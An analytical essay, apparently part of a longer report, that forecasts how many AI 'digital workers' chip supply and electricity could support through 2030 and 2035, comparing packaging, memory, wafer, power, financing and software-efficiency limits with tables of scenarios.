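In January 2026, The Decoder reported that the 15 million H100e then on record needed "over 10 gigawatts". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that such figures cover only the chips' own rated power, and that a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much. The reported figure therefore supports AI 2027 less than it seems to.

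AI 2027 correctly expected packaging and memory to limit chip production at first. It projected that raw packaging capacity would double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips would be harder to make. It considered logic wafers very unlikely to limit production before the end of 2027, but TSMC's 3 nm capacity was already short in 2026. It expected wafer supply to slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, which now looks reasonable.

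Both studies underestimated how much electricity AI companies would find, and any new forecast of a power limit, including the calculation below, could be too low for the same reason. According to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis said in March that power was not the ultimate constraint and that the bottleneck was moving from packaging to the EUV machines that print logic wafers.

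Growth rates alone don't show which limit binds first, because a resource that starts out plentiful can grow slowly for years without limiting anything. Some comparisons use only growth rates anyway. In a teaching model from a Stanford course, energy is the binding constraint because its capacity grows slowest, at 15% a year, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth and 45% for chip production. The 15% is also far too low for AI, whose power in operation doubled in 2026 by the estimates used here.

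### Two forecasts of a sequence

Some writers expect the limits to bind one after another. In *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?* (October 2025), the pseudonymous commentator Fighter's World predicted that packaging would be the bottleneck from 2024 to 2026, that power grids and data centre approvals would be the bottleneck from 2027 to 2035, and that companies would then be short of proprietary data, suitable workflows and talent.

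In the same article's three scenarios for 2030 to 2035, slow grid expansion and modest software gains would allow tens of millions of digital workers, steady progress would allow hundreds of millions, and a breakthrough in algorithms would allow tens of billions. These are one person's scenarios, and the summary on the website BestHub contains errors, such as putting ChatGPT's traffic at 40 billion messages a day, ten times Epoch AI's figure.

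The scenarios' timing holds up better than their worker numbers. At 15 workers per H100e, the world's chips could already run about 300 million workers at the end of 2026, so the two lower scenarios would mean little growth or a decline. Fighter's World forecast that TSMC would have packaging capacity of only 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, about half of current estimates. The scenarios also exclude workers whose errors and supervision would cost more than their work is worth, so their totals are lower than the number of workers the chips could run.

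01.me projects a similar sequence, with packaging as the main bottleneck in 2026, power and the grid in 2030, and semiconductor physics in 2035. It projects 6.8 million digital employees in 2026, 1.4 billion in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. Chips and software contribute about equally to this growth. By 2035, the number of chips rises 60-fold and model efficiency 52-fold, and other gains add more.

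Multiplying the 2026 figure by the growth in chips and in model efficiency gives about 950 million workers in 2030 and 21 billion in 2035. The published total for 2035 is more than three times as large. The difference is hard to trace, but it may come from expected gains in utilisation and chip quality.

The argument that physics will be the binding limit in 2035 is even weaker. 01.me predicts that transistors will stop shrinking between 2028 and 2030, but this prediction is partly based on treating the process name "2 nm" as a real length. Even if transistors stop shrinking then, chips can keep improving for years.

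### Workers allowed by chips and by power

The calculation below assumes that each H100e running inference supports 15 digital workers and that 44% of computing is used for inference. Each H100e in operation therefore supports 6.6 digital workers on average. Both assumptions come from estimates for OpenAI and are held fixed until 2035.

The slow and fast cases for chip supply in 2030 are the totals implied by packaging plans, and the middle case is their geometric mean. After 2030, logic wafers matter more than packaging. The slow, middle and fast cases assume that the number of wafers used for AI chips grows by 10%, 15% and 25% a year, and computing per wafer by 10%, 20% and 40%. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the output of advanced wafers to grow by 5% to 20% a year, so the fast case also requires AI chips to take a growing share of that output.

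| Chip supply | H100e sold by end of 2030 | Workers in 2030 | H100e sold by end of 2035 | Workers in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 550 million | 3.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 billion |
| Middle | 940 million | 6.2 billion | 6.9 billion | 46 billion |
| Fast | 1.6 billion | 11 billion | 32 billion | 210 billion |

These totals include every chip ever sold. Retirements would matter most in the slow case, where chips from before 2030 make up about 15% of the 2035 total.

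The power estimate starts from sites with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which should run about 1.75 million H100e per gigawatt, including cooling. Computing per watt in new chips is then assumed to rise by 11%, 22% or 40% a year, and the average chip in use is assumed to be two years old. In the middle case, a gigawatt runs 2.6 million H100e in 2030 and 7 million in 2035.

| Power for AI | Workers, slow efficiency gains | Workers, middle gains | Workers, fast gains |
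|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, low: 80 GW | 1.1 billion | 1.4 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 2030, middle: 170 GW | 2.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 2030, high: 300 GW | 4.2 billion | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 2035, low: 120 GW | 2.8 billion | 5.6 billion | 14 billion |
| 2035, middle: 350 GW | 8.2 billion | 16 billion | 42 billion |
| 2035, high: 800 GW | 19 billion | 37 billion | 95 billion |

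The lower of the two limits, power or chips, caps the number of digital workers. In the middle cases, power is the lower limit in both years. It allows 2.9 billion workers in 2030, when chips would allow 6.2 billion, and 16 billion in 2035, about a third of what chips would allow. Running all the chips in the middle case would take 360 GW in 2030 and 980 GW in 2035, more than even the high case for power provides.

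In practice, most of the surplus chips would never be made, because companies don't keep buying chips they can't power, and TSMC checks whether its customers' sites have power before it expands. A power limit would therefore appear partly as lower chip production, and the power and chip limits might look equally tight.

Chips bind before power if chips are scarce and power is plentiful. In the slow chip case, the chips sold by 2030 could support 3.6 billion workers, fewer than the high power case allows at any rate of efficiency gain. Memory could be an even tighter limit. If HBM output grows by only 50% a year, the world would have about 400 million H100e in 2030, enough for 2.6 billion workers. That is slightly below the middle power cap, so a modest change in either figure could change which one binds first.

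#### When power takes over

In late 2026 packaging, memory and advanced wafers are all short, so chip supply is still the main limit on growth. In the middle cases, power becomes the tighter limit in 2027. Companies would buy about 60 million H100e that year, which would need 35 GW even if all of them were Rubin chips, but only 30 GW of power would be added. In 2028 the new chips would need about 54 GW, and the power added would still be 30 GW. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, so most of the large sites that could open by the end of 2028 are already under construction or about to be.

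Goldman Sachs also expects a shortage around then. Fortune (2026) reports a projected shortfall of 45 GW for US data centres in 2028 and a need for 72 GW of new capacity through 2030. The size of a projected shortfall depends on how much developers would build with unlimited power, which nobody can observe, so the timing is more useful than the exact figure.

#### Physics

The power table accounts for semiconductor physics through its efficiency cases. In 2035, a gigawatt supports five times as many workers in the fast case as in the slow one. The range is narrower for 2030 because new designs will have had less time to replace old ones.

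The physical limit on chip efficiency would allow far more digital workers. By the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, conventional chips could do about 154 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as Rubin. If every chip in 2035 worked at that limit, 350 GW could run about 620 billion digital workers. If the limit is five times lower, 350 GW could still run about 125 billion, roughly eight times the middle cap. Both figures leave out the energy that main memory uses, but the limit is still unlikely to bind by 2035.

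#### How wide the uncertainty is

The number of workers per H100e is by far the least certain input. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI implies 0.8 to 625 workers per H100e. With power and efficiency at their middle values, this range gives a cap of 160 million to 120 billion workers in 2030 and 870 million to 680 billion in 2035.

The ranges for power and efficiency are narrow by comparison. The high case for power is 3.8 times the low case in 2030 and 6.7 times in 2035. If all the ranges are equally likely to contain the true value and the inputs are independent, the number of workers per H100e accounts for about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of digital workers in 2030, and 88% in 2035.

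However, this ratio does not affect which limit binds, because it multiplies the chip and power figures equally. Which limit binds depends on how many chips factories make, how much power data centres get, and how much power each chip needs. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that power will be tight in 2030 and still have little idea whether the available power will support 500 million workers or 50 billion.

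### How long the recent trend can last

The computing capacity of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and computing per watt about 1.4-fold at best. If the total stock grows at the same rate as new sales, its power needs grow by:

2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8-fold a year

Starting from 50 GW at the end of 2026, AI would need 500 GW at the end of 2030. It would pass 3,500 GW, the world's present average electricity generation, in the spring of 2034. Generation will also grow, but growth of 3% a year would delay the crossing by only about five months.

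The crossing would come earlier if efficiency improved more slowly. Operations per watt grew by 28% a year from Hopper to Rubin, and continuing at that rate would put the crossing in 2033. At the middle case's 22%, it would come in late 2032. Computing growth could also slow by itself. Epoch AI finds some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin.

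Nobody expects AI to use all the world's electricity, so the trend has to slow well before 2034. If it continued, AI would use 89 GW by the end of 2027, already more than the 80 GW in the middle power case. In the middle case, the computing in operation grows about 1.8-fold a year until 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that. This is much slower than 2.5-fold, but the world would still have almost 60 times as much AI computing running in 2035 as in 2026.

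Cheaper chips make the power problem worse. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, while performance per watt improves by 40% at most. If a company spends the same amount on chips every year, each year's purchase will therefore need at least 6% more power than the previous year's. If performance per watt improves by only 28% a year, it will need 16% more.

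This is also why Epoch AI expected power to become a larger part of the cost. It calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of a company's chips, rising to 40% by 2030. That is much more than the 7% of data centre cost in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which covers only generation. Companies could probably afford either, so the main obstacle is still how long it takes to get equipment and connections.

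### If each task needs less computing

The calculation so far holds computing per worker fixed, but software is improving quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test, and Epoch AI has also reported falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for different levels of performance.

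A price fall of 5-fold to 13-fold a year overstates the fall in computing needed, because part of it comes from chips that do more per dollar, which the hardware figures already include. Dividing by that 1.49-fold yearly gain leaves a fall of about 3.4-fold to 8.7-fold a year. Some of this may come from sellers accepting lower profits. The rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and from better ways of running them.

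Even the low end of the software estimates is much faster than any hardware trend. In the middle case, the AI computing in operation grows almost 60-fold between 2026 and 2035. Software that cut the computing needed per task 3.4-fold a year would achieve the same gain in a little over three years, or in less than two at 8.7-fold a year.

The table shows how the middle power cap changes if computing per worker rises or falls at a steady rate from the end of 2026.

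| Computing per worker | Workers in 2030 | Workers in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 180 million | 32 million |
| Stays the same | 2.9 billion | 16 billion |
| Falls by a third every year | 15 billion | 630 billion |
| Falls by two-thirds every year | 240 billion | 320 trillion |

The last figure is about 40,000 digital workers for each person on Earth. There wouldn't be enough work for that many, so if the electricity needed for today's tasks fell at this rate, demand would limit the number of workers long before power did. Power would still limit how many could run, and 10% more electricity would run about 10% more workers, whatever the software.

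Software gains may also affect some limits more than others. A smaller model needs less arithmetic, memory and power. Storing old prompts saves arithmetic but takes up memory, so doing it heavily could make HBM scarcer.

#### Why the savings may disappear

These price falls apply to a fixed level of performance, but users move to more capable models. Better software lets developers run the same model for less, or a more capable one for the same money. As long as AI makes expensive mistakes, many customers will prefer the more capable model.

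01.me expects this to happen in 2026 and 2027, with all efficiency gains going into more reliable work. It expects companies to realise that they don't need the best models for data entry, and to switch to small ones from about 2028. The dates are guesses. The computing per worker falls quickly for tasks that a small model can do well, but may not fall at all for work that only the newest models can do.

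Harder tasks take more steps and sometimes a larger model. In GATE, tasks well beyond a model's training take 10 to 100 times the usual computing. Longer prompts could cut a chip's output about 40-fold, or 10-fold if the operator stores the old parts of the prompt. A worker that needed a model with ten times as many active parameters and 40 times the computing for long prompts would use 400 times as much computing as before. That would cancel three to five years of software gains. But each of these increases happens only once, so they could offset software gains until 2035 only if tasks kept getting harder every year.

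The prices American companies pay have fallen much more slowly than the benchmark prices. The price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents, according to data from Ramp, which manages company spending (Fortune, 2026). That is a little less than threefold a year if March to September counts as half a year. Part of the decline comes from customers switching to cheaper models, as the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The price per task may have fallen less if agents now use more tokens per task.

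Model companies also reduce the computing used per request. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that ChatGPT's default mode sends easy questions to quick models and hard ones to models that run for longer before answering, and that Anthropic began giving users a smaller model by default. Epoch AI thinks a shortage would push everyday users towards cheaper models, while those willing to pay more would keep using the best ones. A power shortage could therefore make computing per worker fall faster for ordinary tasks.

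### Financing, demand and deliberate slowdowns

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that up-front price, the middle power case, which adds 30 GW a year, would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. The high case, which adds about 100 GW in 2030, would cost $3.8 trillion.

The Information describes capital, rather than computing, as the primary bottleneck. It arrives at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion by combining McKinsey's projection of 156 GW of data centre demand in 2030 with a figure of up to $50 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some of those data centres already exist, so the remaining cost is smaller.

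Money seems to be getting tighter. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, the group as a whole will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at that pace.

But investors have continued to pay for growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, its spending would reach $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029, so a slowdown is certain even if financing doesn't cause it. Financing seems more likely to bind between 2028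 and 2030 than in 2027, because much of the construction in 2027 will already have funding.

Whether investors keep paying depends on demand. If a data centre's up-front cost is spread over five years, each gigawatt must earn about $8.5 billion a year to break even. For the middle case's 350 GW in 2035, that is about $3 trillion a year, or 5% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. At 17 million digital workers per gigawatt in 2030, each would cost only about $500 a year. Employers would pay that for reliable work, but much of the capacity might go to tasks worth less than the cost of checking the results.

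Evidence on demand is mixed. Fortune takes falling token prices as a sign that new models aren't causing lasting rises in the price of computing. But average prices can fall even when demand is strong, since customers are moving to cheaper models and suppliers are becoming more efficient. Providers still limit how much subscribers can use, because a flat fee doesn't cover the cost of very heavy use.

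In May Epoch AI cited an estimate that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could handle that load with a large model unless prompts were very long, so demand from agents matters most. If use of agents levels off, companies may cancel data centres before the power limit binds, and the number of digital workers would stay below every middle case.

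Laboratories could also slow down deliberately, for safety or other reasons, and the effect on capacity would depend on what they stopped. If a company like OpenAI paused all training and experiments and used those chips for inference, the share of its computing used for inference would rise from 44% to 100%, and it could run about 2.3 times as many digital workers. However, its models would stop improving, so the workers could not take on new kinds of tasks.

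A pause in running the most capable models would reduce the number of digital workers in use but leave the hardware in place. Only a pause in building data centres or buying chips would lower capacity. In the middle case, a one-year delay of that kind would leave the world with a little over half the running computing it would otherwise have had in 2030. A single company's pause would do much less, because others could buy the chips and power it gave up.
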